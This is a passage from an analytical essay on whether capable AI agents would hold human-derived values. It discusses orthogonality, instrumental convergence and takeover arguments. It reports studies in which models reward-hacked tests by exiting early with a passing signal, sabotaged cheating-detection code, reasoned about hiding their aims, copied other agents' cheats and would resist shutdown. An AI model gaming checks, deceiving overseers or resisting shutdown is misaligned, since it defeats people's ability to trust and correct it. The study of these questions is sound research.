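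Byrnes's claim that imitation explains nearly everything looks less secure than it did in February 2026. Even Heylighen, who doubts that more computing power will bring superintelligence, grants that AI has recently had impressive results in proving or disproving mathematical conjectures. These results go well beyond copying what a skilled person would have written. They still fall short of Byrnes's sealed box, because people had posed the problems and built most of the mathematics around them. Byrnes could also say that search produced the results, but he would then have to explain why the systems have not become ruthless.

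Byrnes says he would "definitely" feel confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning from a random start, and got a system that wasn't psychopathic. He would "probably" feel confused if a model went through so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning was unreadable in any language, and it still behaved decently. He would "maybe" feel confused if reinforcement learning led to results that the pretrained model had almost no chance of producing, such as one in $10^{100}$. In the model above, $r/\beta$ would have to be about 230 to make such a result as likely as not, so starting habits that earned a lower score would almost disappear. Decent behaviour after training that strong would need an explanation other than imitation.

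### Whether models have consistent preferences

Experiments on trained models can test parts of this dispute. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether language models have preferences consistent enough to count as values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then showed 23 models pairs of these and made the models choose. They assumed that a model's valuation of each outcome $x$ varies around an average $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$, so that the probability of its preferring $x$ to $y$ is

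$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have averages of 1.0 and 0.2 and variances of 0.32, for example, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose the first about 84% of the time. If a model's choices were arbitrary, no set of averages would fit them well.

The fit improved with model size. The largest models had cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force and to having their own values changed.

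Some of the preferences were disturbing. The team fitted a curve $U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$ to the value a model assigned to $N$ units of a good $X$, such as lives saved in a particular country, and calculated how much of one good the model would trade for another. In the preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth about as much as ten American ones, and the model's own wellbeing was worth more than that of a middle-class American.

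Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models from different companies had more similar preferences, and they suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text. The preferences would then be derived from society in a loose sense. But hardly any writer believes that a Japanese life is worth ten American lives, so the model did not learn this value from people who held it. It might have picked up a pattern in how often, or how sympathetically, people write about different countries. A value learned that way would be some evidence that pretraining on human text can produce final goals that no society holds.

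That depends on whether the exchange rate is a value. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test, but had models make each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. Across five models and more than 1.2 million choices, the broad order of 50 outcomes stayed the same, but the exchange rates typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A change of that size could turn GPT-4o's ten-to-one rate into four to one or twenty-five to one.

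The form of the curve explains part of this, because a modest shift in preference can look dramatic when expressed as an exchange rate. If $a$ is 1 for both goods, a gap of 2.3 between their $b$ values gives an exchange rate of ten to one, since $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. Changing that gap by 0.9 changes the rate by a factor of about 2.5.

Trhlik and colleagues also had the models compare 15 countries on six traits, including how beautiful the people are and how long they live. In 37% of the comparisons between two writing tasks, the task made a statistically significant difference to the choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was affected most, and the smallest model least. All five models were more favourable to poorer countries when writing a video script than they were on average, and less favourable when given no task. A system that has learned how different people write for different audiences might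 well rank countries differently because it is writing for Reddit, but an agent with one fixed set of final goals should not.

Consistent answers also don't show that a model will act on them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the basic procedure with seven newer models, using choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back, but the paper concludes that these preferences don't become incentives. A ranking that doesn't affect what a model does is at most a weak candidate for a final goal.

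### Values in everyday use

Anthropic's study *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined the values that the company's model, Claude, expressed to real users. The team started with 700,000 anonymised conversations from one week in February 2025, kept the roughly 308,000 that called for some judgement, and used a language model to list the values in Claude's replies. They found 3,307 different values. The most common were professional values such as helpfulness, transparency and thoroughness. Claude strongly supported the user's own values in about 28% of the conversations, reframed them in nearly 7% and resisted them in 3%. Values such as dominance and amorality appeared occasionally, and the team thought most of these cases came from users who had tricked the model into ignoring its training.

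Most of these values are recognisably society's, but the study can't show that they are final goals. An asocial agent that benefited from satisfying customers would also sound helpful and thorough. The 3% is more informative, because refusing a user seldom pleases them. But Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, and a system might have learned to refuse only because refusals earned a better score.

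### Narrow training with wide effects

More revealing experiments start with a well-behaved model and change one thing. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exercises in which an assistant supplied code with a security hole and didn't mention it. The examples contained nothing about politics or ethics. The team then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, including claims that AIs should enslave humans and suggestions of Nazi leaders as dinner guests. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

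In a control experiment, the code was equally insecure, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples stayed well behaved. The difference must therefore lie in what the examples imply about the person writing the code, who is malicious if they secretly plant security holes but not if they are helping a teacher. GPT-4o seems to have taken on the rest of the malicious character along with the bad code.

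Other groups confirmed and extended the result. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity in an affected model that they called a "toxic persona". In ordinary text, this pattern was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. A few hundred training examples of good behaviour were enough to realign the model.

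These models are poor examples of asocial agents because their antisocial behavior came from human writing, as one would expect if pretraining teaches a model to write as almost anyone. An agent that cared only about insecure code would have no reason to choose Nazis as dinner guests. The experiments also count against Garfinkel's view that goals and abilities are hard to separate, at least for language models. Training on a few thousand examples reversed the model's apparent values, and training on a few hundred changed them back, while the model kept most of its knowledge.

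Betley and colleagues chose their examples to study bad behaviour, but in November 2025 Anthropic showed that something similar could come out of ordinary training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early with a signal that all its tests had passed. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to such tricks, and the model learned to cheat.

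At about the same point, the model began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the team asked it to help write software for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In about half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims behind a friendly answer. Standard safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own.

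This is closer to what Byrnes fears, because reinforcement learning rewarded a result and the model found a dishonest way to get it. But the team then added a line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. The reward was the same in both versions, but the new line meant that the trick no longer counted as breaking a rule. That change would affect only a system that has learned what people think of rule-breakers. The cheating itself might come from an asocial search for reward, but most of the sabotage and deceit seems to come from what the model has learned about the sort of character who cheats.

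The documents and tasks in that study came from people, but a model can also learn from other models. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating also carried over to new tasks.

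Vaid found that seeing a teammate's cheat rejected did little to stop agents from copying it, which suggests that they were not copying it simply because it had been shown to work. They apparently treated their teammates' behaviour as a guide to how to behave in that setting. People often pick up norms this way, and a text predictor would do the same, since a record that contains one cheat is more likely to contain another. So the agents learned a standard of conduct from other AIs, though it is less clear that any of them came to value cheating for its own sake. If later models learn from the records of such agents, they could acquire standards that no human society taught them. By the definition used here, they would be asocial with respect to people, even though they conformed thoroughly to one another's standards.

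### What would show that a model is asocial

None of these experiments found a capable model that lacked society's values. Most of the bad behaviour they did find would be unexpected in such a model, so it is not evidence of one.

*Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, an essay written for a contest on AI risk, suggests testing whether AIs ever hold back from useful actions because of human values that nobody deliberately gave them. Its example is that people on the internet love cute cats, so an AI trained on the internet might refuse to sacrifice countless cats for a tiny gain towards its goal. If a model never held back across many such cases, whether they involved cats, graves or promises to the dead, that would suggest it had no such values. In each case, holding back would have to bring no advantage, and the model would have to believe nobody was watching. This is hard to arrange,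 because models can often tell when they are being tested.

The Anthropic and Vaid experiments suggest tests that rely less on secrecy. Permission matters to an asocial agent only if it changes the consequences. If the laboratory AI is asocial, telling it that a trick is allowed might make it use the trick more, but should not make it less likely to sabotage something else. It should also copy a colleague's cheat more readily if the cheat succeeded than if it failed. A model that behaved this way in both tests would be responding to consequences, whereas the models in those studies responded to what an action means to people.

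Researchers could also get evidence from training history by giving the same rewards to two broadly capable systems, one trained on human text and one not, and comparing how they treat people when nothing is at stake. AlphaZero and the self-play drivers are too narrow for this comparison, and nobody has yet built a system that can hold a conversation or run a laboratory without having learned from human text.

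The most direct test would be to change what the model represents internally. Suppose researchers could find where the laboratory AI represents the harm a plan would do to the technicians, and could change that estimate without changing its prediction of the battery's energy density or of how anyone would react. If the AI cared about the technicians at all, some of its choices should change. If it kept choosing the same plans however large the estimated harm became, it would be predicting their suffering but giving it no weight.

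## Whether a capable agent would reason its way to better goals

Suppose the laboratory AI wants only energy density and does not care about the technicians at all. It can still think about anything, including moral philosophy. One might argue that a machine able to prove theorems and run a company would eventually notice that energy density is a poor goal. If so, an indifferent agent might not stay indifferent for long.

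### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn this thought into an objection to the usual argument that AI threatens humanity's existence. They reconstruct that argument as follows:

1. Developers could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
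3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In premise 1 it means general intelligence, a greater degree of the human ability to think about more or less anything. In premise 2 it means instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. An argument that switches meanings like this is invalid.

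Müller and Cannon argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises doesn't solve the problem. If both premises are about general intelligence, premise 2 becomes doubtful, because people examine their goals and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds. If both are about instrumental intelligence, premise 1 becomes doubtful, because a chess program that can reason only about the board threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to reason beyond the original problem and work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They see no reason why a machine with the general's breadth of view would never consider which goals are worth having.

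They also imagine a vastly improved Go program and list the thoughts it could have under the usual argument. It could think that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but apparently not that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. This distinction looks arbitrary to them.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can think of no kind of reasoning that would not serve some goal. The general, for example, gives up the battle only because she wants to win the war.

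Häggström says that the Go program can certainly consider whether keeping promises is better, but it may not agree, since a more intelligent agent is also less likely to believe false claims. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is not better when the number of wins is the same either way, and a clever program will see that. If "better" means "breaks fewer of the Ten Commandments", the program may agree that keeping promises is better without changing its behavior. The objection needs a sense of "better" on which recognizing that keeping promises is better would also move the program to keep them.

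### Keeping a goal

Häggström points out that an agent deciding whether to change its goal can judge the options only by the goal it has now. If the laboratory AI considers protecting the river instead, it will compare the two goals by which leads to denser batteries, and it will nearly always stick with batteries. This is why Bostrom and others count goal preservation among the instrumental goals that very different agents would share.

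The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a clever paperclip maximiser couldn't abandon its narrow goal for a worthier one. Häggström answered that an AI which did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal, because it would have wanted them only until it found something better by some deeper measure. He later conceded that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that stable, narrow final goals are possible.

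Whether an agent keeps its goal depends on how it judges the future. Suppose the laboratory AI can add 10 points of energy density a year for ten years. After the first year, it could swap its goal for one that takes no effort, such as wanting seven to be a prime number, and score 100 every year.

| How the agent judges the future | Keep the goal | Exchange it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the goal it has now | 100 | 10 | Keep |
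| Each year by the goal it will have that year | 100 | 910 | Exchange |
| By the first year alone | 10 | 10 | No preference |

Let $V_t$ be the agent's goal in year $t$ and $s_t$ the state of the world in that year. An agent that judges every year by its present goal maximises $\sum_t V_0(s_t)$, so it has a reason to protect that goal. An agent that judges each year by that year's goal maximises $\sum_t V_t(s_t)$ and has no such reason.

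Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires even this agent to protect its goal. An online discussion of the paper simplifies one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she no longer wants a blue wall and stops. So she supposedly never neglects a goal while she has it. A critic in the discussion answers that she neglects it when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue then and pressing is a necessary means to it.

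The critic seems to be right about anyone who wants the wall to *be* blue. Southan and his co-authors could still be right about someone who wants only to act on whatever goals she has at the time. They claim only that it would not be irrational for AIs to change their goals, not that AIs will do so. A forecast depends more on which sort of agent developers will build, and a company with a twenty-year battery programme has little use for an AI that is content to stop caring about batteries partway through.

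### An agent that rewrites its own score

Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, expects every superintelligence that people design to replace its goal with one that takes no effort. His model is an agent that solves a sliding puzzle of eight numbered tiles. It scores 100 for putting the tiles in order, minus 1 for each move. Menezes then lets the agent rewrite the scoring rule so that every arrangement scores infinity. No solution can score higher, so the agent rewrites the rule and stops moving tiles.

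He argues that safeguards would only delay this, because a superintelligence could find a way round any of them. The delay might even be dangerous, since it would give the AI more time to start an evolutionary process, and whatever that process produced would be determined to survive.

AI researchers call this kind of shortcut "wireheading". *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives a general answer that also fits the puzzle. Menezes's agent compares the two options by the scores it would get. Rewriting the rule leaves the tiles in a jumble, which earns nothing under the old rule, so an agent that wanted the tiles in order wouldn't do it. An agent that did rewrite the rule would have wanted a high score all along.

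A laboratory AI that wanted only high meter readings might likewise neglect its batteries, but it would be no closer to caring about the river.

### Changing a goal to win trust

Sometimes an agent does better by its present goal if it gives that goal up. Häggström imagines that a stronger AI, which wants to preserve ecosystems and can read other AIs' goals, captures a paperclip maximiser. If the captive adopts the stronger AI's goal, its captor will build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. Judged by the number of paperclips, the captive should accept. (On one controversial theory of rational choice, it should refuse, because agents known to refuse such threats would attract fewer of them.)

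Trade offers a less violent case. Suppose the nickel supplier has to ship before the laboratory AI pays. The nickel is worth 5 to the AI and the price is 2. Once the nickel arrives, the AI nets 3 if it pays and 5 if it doesn't, so in a one-off deal it won't pay. The supplier foresees this and ships nothing, so the AI gets 0. If the AI gives itself a dislike of breaking promises that outweighs 2 points of gain, it will pay, and a supplier who can see the change will ship. By its original measure, the AI then gets 3 instead of 0. This works even for the last delivery before the AI's own refinery opens, when the prospect of future business no longer gives it a reason to pay.

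Miller and colleagues think most such changes require three things. The agent must expect the change to advance its old goal, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to see its goals at least partly. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the supplier would have to know that the AI had really changed and had not secretly arranged to change back. In the story that opens their paper, a paperclip maximiser reforms itself to reassure its programmers, then searches its own code extensively for a hidden mechanism, perhaps planted by its earlier self, that would restore the old goal. Being able to rewrite itself also makes an agent's reputation less valuable, because an agent that has cheated can win back trust by publicly reforming.

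The result also depends on the environment. An agent far stronger than all others has no reason to change its goal to suit them. One that competes with many equals for survival might give up nearly all of its original goal, and agents that began with quite different goals would end up much alike. Miller and colleagues therefore reject what they call the strong orthogonality thesis, that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in any environment. They keep the weak version, which requires only that each combination be possible in some environment.

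If the laboratory AI came to dislike breaking promises because suppliers reward that trait, it would have acquired a society-derived value through entirely asocial reasoning, and would no longer be asocial. That value would still restrain the AI after the refinery had opened, when incentives no longer would. But the AI would have to adopt it while it still needed the supplier.

### Working out what a goal means

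The argument for goal preservation assumes that the agent knows what its goal is. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that it would. An agent with the goal of making paperclips might not know whether staples count, or whether something 20 nanometres long counts when it could never hold paper. "Energy density" raises similar questions, such as whether the casing is part of the weight and whether a cell that bursts on its second charge is a battery. Nobody could settle every such question in advance, so the AI would have to work out some of the answers itself.

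Petersen argues that an AI could correct its idea of a good battery by the standard of coherence, in which beliefs and aims have to fit together and any of them can be revised. This is meant to answer the objection that any further standard the AI used would seem to be its real final goal, while a change made without one would be arbitrary and the AI wouldn't have learned anything. When Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, one can say that he has found a better route to happiness, which he always wanted, or that his final goal has changed. Petersen doubts that there is a sharp line between the two.

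From there he argues towards ethics. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its own future selves. Software can split and copy itself, so it will find no clear boundary between a future self and a separate successor that carries on the same purpose. It will also see that its designers belong to the same line of purpose, and it will ask why they wanted paperclips. They wanted useful ones, and paperclips are useful only if there are paper and people. The designers' aims are connected to other people's, so the AI ends up looking for a plan that makes sense of everyone's goals. Petersen thinks this is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

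The argument's weak point is its move from consulting other people's goals to sharing them. A historian may need to know what Napoleon wanted in order to interpret one of his orders, but doesn't come to want the conquest of Russia as a result. The laboratory AI could likewise study its designers to find out what they meant by "battery" without caring why they wanted one.

*Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) discusses Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to realise whatever values somebody has written down and sealed in an envelope. The AI would learn all it could about the writer and keep revising its guesses about those values, but its goal would stay the same. Whether it ended up caring for people would depend on what was in the envelope.

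Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. That is reasonable for an argument with so many steps, since six independent steps, each 82% likely, would give about the same figure. He also allows an exception for goals simple enough to specify completely. He says we would still be in serious trouble if such a goal could drive a superintelligence. Energy density under a fixed test procedure might be such a goal.

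### Knowing what is right

An agent might not need to consult anybody's goals if it could discover moral facts the way it discovers facts about lithium. Häggström says this would help only if moral facts existed, a sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and knowing them would make it act accordingly. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but accepts that if it holds, most of his argument about goal preservation fails.

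Dung notes that two of these assumptions are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of those who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right brings some motivation to do it. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung expects realists to be more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

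His main reply doesn't depend on how many philosophers hold each view. Imagine a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives wise advice but feels no pull to follow any of it. Most internalists don't deny that such a person could exist, only that the professor sincerely judges anything to be right or wrong. Someone can recite a creed without believing it in the same way. Now suppose that the laboratory AI says that poisoning the river is wrong and then poisons it. Internalism implies that the AI didn't make a genuine moral judgement, but not that it would leave the river alone. Many internalists also restrict their claim that moral judgements are motivating to people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and the AI may be neither.

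A follower of Kant could insist that the professor does not really understand why cruelty is wrong, because anyone who did would be motivated to avoid it. By that standard, an AI without this motivation would be ignorant about an important subject, and perhaps nobody should call it superintelligent. But it could still be better than any human at chemistry, planning and misleading inspectors. Ruling that out would require evidence that these skills bring moral insight. Railton's idea that ethical and general learning have a common root would, if correct, connect the two, but there is little evidence for it.

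People do change their final goals, though, which raises the question of why a cleverer being wouldn't. Dung suggests that an AI's final goals are more like basic drives, such as eating and breathing, which people don't revise. This isn't very convincing, because hunger strikers decide that something matters more than food. He also suggests that engineers fix an AI's final goals from outside by choosing the reward function, so its reasoning doesn't affect them. But whatever the reward function, training might leave an AI with several half-formed goals that conflict.

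Häggström has a better explanation of why people are flexible about their goals. He thinks they don't know clearly what they want, so they try one aim after another until something suits them. Müller and Cannon give the example of an adult who lets a child win at chess after realising that the point of the game was for both of them to enjoy it. The adult really is reflecting on a goal, but already cared whether the child was happy. Reflection could similarly improve an AI that had picked up some decent motives from human text along with some bad ones. The single-minded laboratory AI has no decent motives to start from.

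### Good values that nobody taught

Even if the laboratory AI did discover, by reasoning alone, that suffering is bad, and stopped poisoning the river for this reason, its new value would not be derived from society, just as the fact that 17 is prime is not. It would be a good agent but still an asocial one by the definition used here. So even a successful argument from moral realism would show that some agents without values derived from society are harmless or even good, not that capable agents must have such values.

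It could be hard to tell where such a value came from. An AI that objected to suffering after reading human philosophy might have reasoned its way to that view or might be repeating what it had read. One could ask whether it would still object if everything it had read had praised cruelty. Similarly, a pupil can hold out against a mistaken teacher by understanding the proof of a theorem, but not by only memorising the result.

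Objectively good values might also be bad for humans. Häggström explains, with an example from Bostrom, that if pleasure were the only thing that mattered, a superintelligence would have moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are unlikely to be the best arrangement, so it would have reason to convert them too. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to maximize pleasure. An agent that had learned its values from people would be more likely to share their partiality for humans.

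Reflection might limit which goals an agent ends up with without leading every agent to the same ones. Armstrong suggested to Häggström that reflecting agents might settle on any of a limited number of stable goals, depending on where they began. If so, designers would have to start an AI close enough to a good goal.

### What the public expects

Ordinary people tend to assume that intelligence and good motives go together. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, most of them British. In one, 695 people read that experts had found an agent (a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI) to be very high or very low in either intelligence or morality. On seven-point scales, participants rated the highly intelligent agents as more moral than the unintelligent ones.

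This might mean only that a clever machine would understand moral rules better, which defenders of the orthogonality thesis accept. Myers and Everett therefore asked separately about moral competence, such as predicting which actions would turn out badly, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. They also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had. In one of these studies, 362 people rated Tom or OmegaAI before and after a breakthrough that made the agent vastly more intelligent. Ratings of moral competence rose most, but ratings of moral motivation also rose, with an effect size of 1.07 for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom (researchers conventionally call 0.8 large).

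In the last study, 365 people said directly what they thought such a breakthrough would change. They expected it to give the AI better motives and make it more trustworthy, but also more dangerous. Results on danger varied between studies, perhaps because people expected a cleverer machine to be kinder but also more capable of doing harm.

The participants judged a fictional AI from a short description, so their answers show what people expect of machines but can't show whether intelligence improves motives. As Myers and Everett say, the orthogonality thesis could be true or false whatever the public believes. They add that more capable AI systems currently tend to agree better with human moral judgements, largely because developers put a lot of work into this. People who attribute the agreement to intelligence may see less need to fund that work.

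## How the asocial agent enters arguments about human extinction

Most arguments that AI could kill everyone begin with an agent that has become far more capable than people without coming to care about them, and the asocial agent is the usual model for it. These arguments don't require the agent to be cruel.

### The classic argument

Writers set the argument out in different ways, but most versions have these steps:

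1. Someone builds an AI agent far more capable than any person or organisation.
2. Its final goal gives no weight to people's lives or wishes.
3. Whatever that goal is, the agent could achieve it better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off.
4. The agent has enough power to take those resources and to defeat anyone who resists.
5. Therefore, it does so, and people die or permanently lose control of their future.

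The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom described in 2003. A superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth, and then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories. People are an obstacle because they use land, steel and electricity that could go into paperclips, and because they would probably try to switch it off. The goal is trivial, so malice can't explain the outcome. The story shows how the steps of the argument fit together, but it isn't evidence for any of them, because it assumes that the machine exists, wants only paperclips and can overpower everyone.

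The asocial agent supplies the indifferent goal in step 2, but it fits imperfectly because the argument requires only indifference to people, whatever the source of the goal. An asocial AI might have come to care about people through reasoning. An AI that had learned contempt for outsiders from a violent sect would have values derived from society, and it might be worse than indifferent.

The goal also has to be one that more resources would always advance. An AI that maximizes paperclips can always use more material, but the laboratory AI needs to make only one battery cell that stores as much energy per kilogram as chemistry allows. After that, seizing another continent's nickel would gain it nothing except perhaps a little more certainty that no denser cell was possible.

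Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, has given a more careful version of the argument, which Thorstad (2026) criticizes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Its premises are that by 2070 developers will be able to build powerful agents and will have strong incentives to do so, and that safe agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. According to the argument, some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people until humanity as a whole has lost control, which would be an existential catastrophe. Asocial agents don't appear in this version. It requires only that the agents' goals be badly wrong, which is possible even after years of contact with people.

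### From useful means to world domination

Step 3 is the claim of instrumental convergence. An agent that wants batteries, poems or proofs will get fewer of them once it is switched off, and money helps with all three. Thorstad thinks that discussions of this idea run together claims of very different strength:

- *Goal Realization*: some means, such as money and survival, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
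- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those means.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

The extinction argument depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but Thorstad finds that the argument's defenders mostly argue for Goal Realization. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

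This is a good reply for most agents we know, but it doesn't work for an asocial agent, because all of that agent's reasons for leaving the bank alone are instrumental, such as the risk of getting caught. Thorstad's objection therefore counts against the assumption that developers will build such an agent, but it is little evidence about what the agent would do if they did.

Even an asocial agent has to compare a takeover with the alternatives. Suppose that going on trading with people is worth $c$ to it, a successful takeover $s$ and a failed one $f$. Let $h$ be the penalty it attaches to the harm that a successful takeover would do to people. If success is worth more than failure even after the penalty, the agent prefers to try when its probability of success, $p$, satisfies

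$$p \;>\; \frac{c-f}{s-h-f}$$

With $c = 100$ and $f = 0$, this gives:

| Value of success ($s$) | Penalty for harming people ($h$) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | above 10% |
| 1,000 | 500 | above 20% |
| 1,000 | 900 | never enough |
| 10,000 | 900 | above 1.1% |

The agent in the top row is indifferent to people but leaves them alone if its chance of winning is below 10%. The agent in the bottom row cares about people but is more dangerous because it has much more to gain. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping", meaning that an agent may value some other goal so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the loss of humanity's control. So an agent's concern for people protects them only if it is large compared with everything else the agent could get.

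Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory to examine the same claim. He concludes that it has some truth but may predict little, because one often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, whether a lithium mine or a newspaper would give the laboratory AI more power depends on its goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because they no longer have to weigh one kind of influence against another. The convergence claim is therefore most informative if one already assumes, as step 4 does, that the agent could win.

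### Counting options

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to put convergence on a mathematical footing. They defined the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function that scores states, $\gamma$ is a discount factor like $\delta$ in the repeated game, and $V^{*}_{R}$ is the most reward the agent could collect starting from $s$. The formula averages over the reward functions the agent might have, leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and scales the result to keep it finite when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Turner and colleagues proved that a state with more options has more power for most reward functions. By "most" they mean that at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour the state with more options as favour the state with fewer.

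Suppose an agent will end up permanently either switched off or in one of nine states it can reach only by staying on. If each of these ten outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, staying on is best nine times out of ten. Turner and colleagues took results like this to suggest that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, and conjectured that very patient ones would gather resources at everyone else's expense.

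Thorstad replies with a thought experiment that replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has 90 states, the same reasoning puts the highest reward there 90 times out of 99. Perhaps most agents would enter and stay, in which case engineers have an easy way to get rid of dangerous ones. Or perhaps any sensible agent would see that the 90 states are much alike and value them about equally. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and an equally poor reason to think that agents will resist being switched off.

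He also objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them. An agent that values being off above everything else will switch itself off, no matter how many of the shuffled versions would have made it resist. Defenders might reply that slightly different training would have given it one of those versions instead, but that is a claim about training, which neither the theorem nor a count of possible minds can support.

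These objections don't make an actual paperclip maximiser any safer. We know its goal, and it can't make paperclips when it is switched off, so we can see without a theorem that it has a reason to avoid shutdown. The theorems don't show that an agent whose goals we don't know will probably behave the same way.

### Whether training produces alien drives

Yudkowsky and Soares tried to fill this gap in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay from November 2025, sums up their central argument roughly as follows:

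1. Anything like current methods will produce AIs with a complex tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. What such an AI would most want is a world that is basically worthless to humans.
3. A superintelligent AI of this kind could take over the world and get what it most wants.
4. So if people build superintelligence by anything like current methods, it will create that worthless world.

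The orthogonality thesis is only that such an agent is possible, while the first of these premises is that training would produce one. Small systems sometimes learn odd goals. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, rewarded for leaving no visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head. He argues that these systems were very simple and that a model trained on text about nearly every subject is unlikely to make such crude mistakes. When he told GPT-4o to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research, it refused and gave moral reasons. The refusal is weak evidence, because an agent that merely knew what people approve of would have given the same answer.

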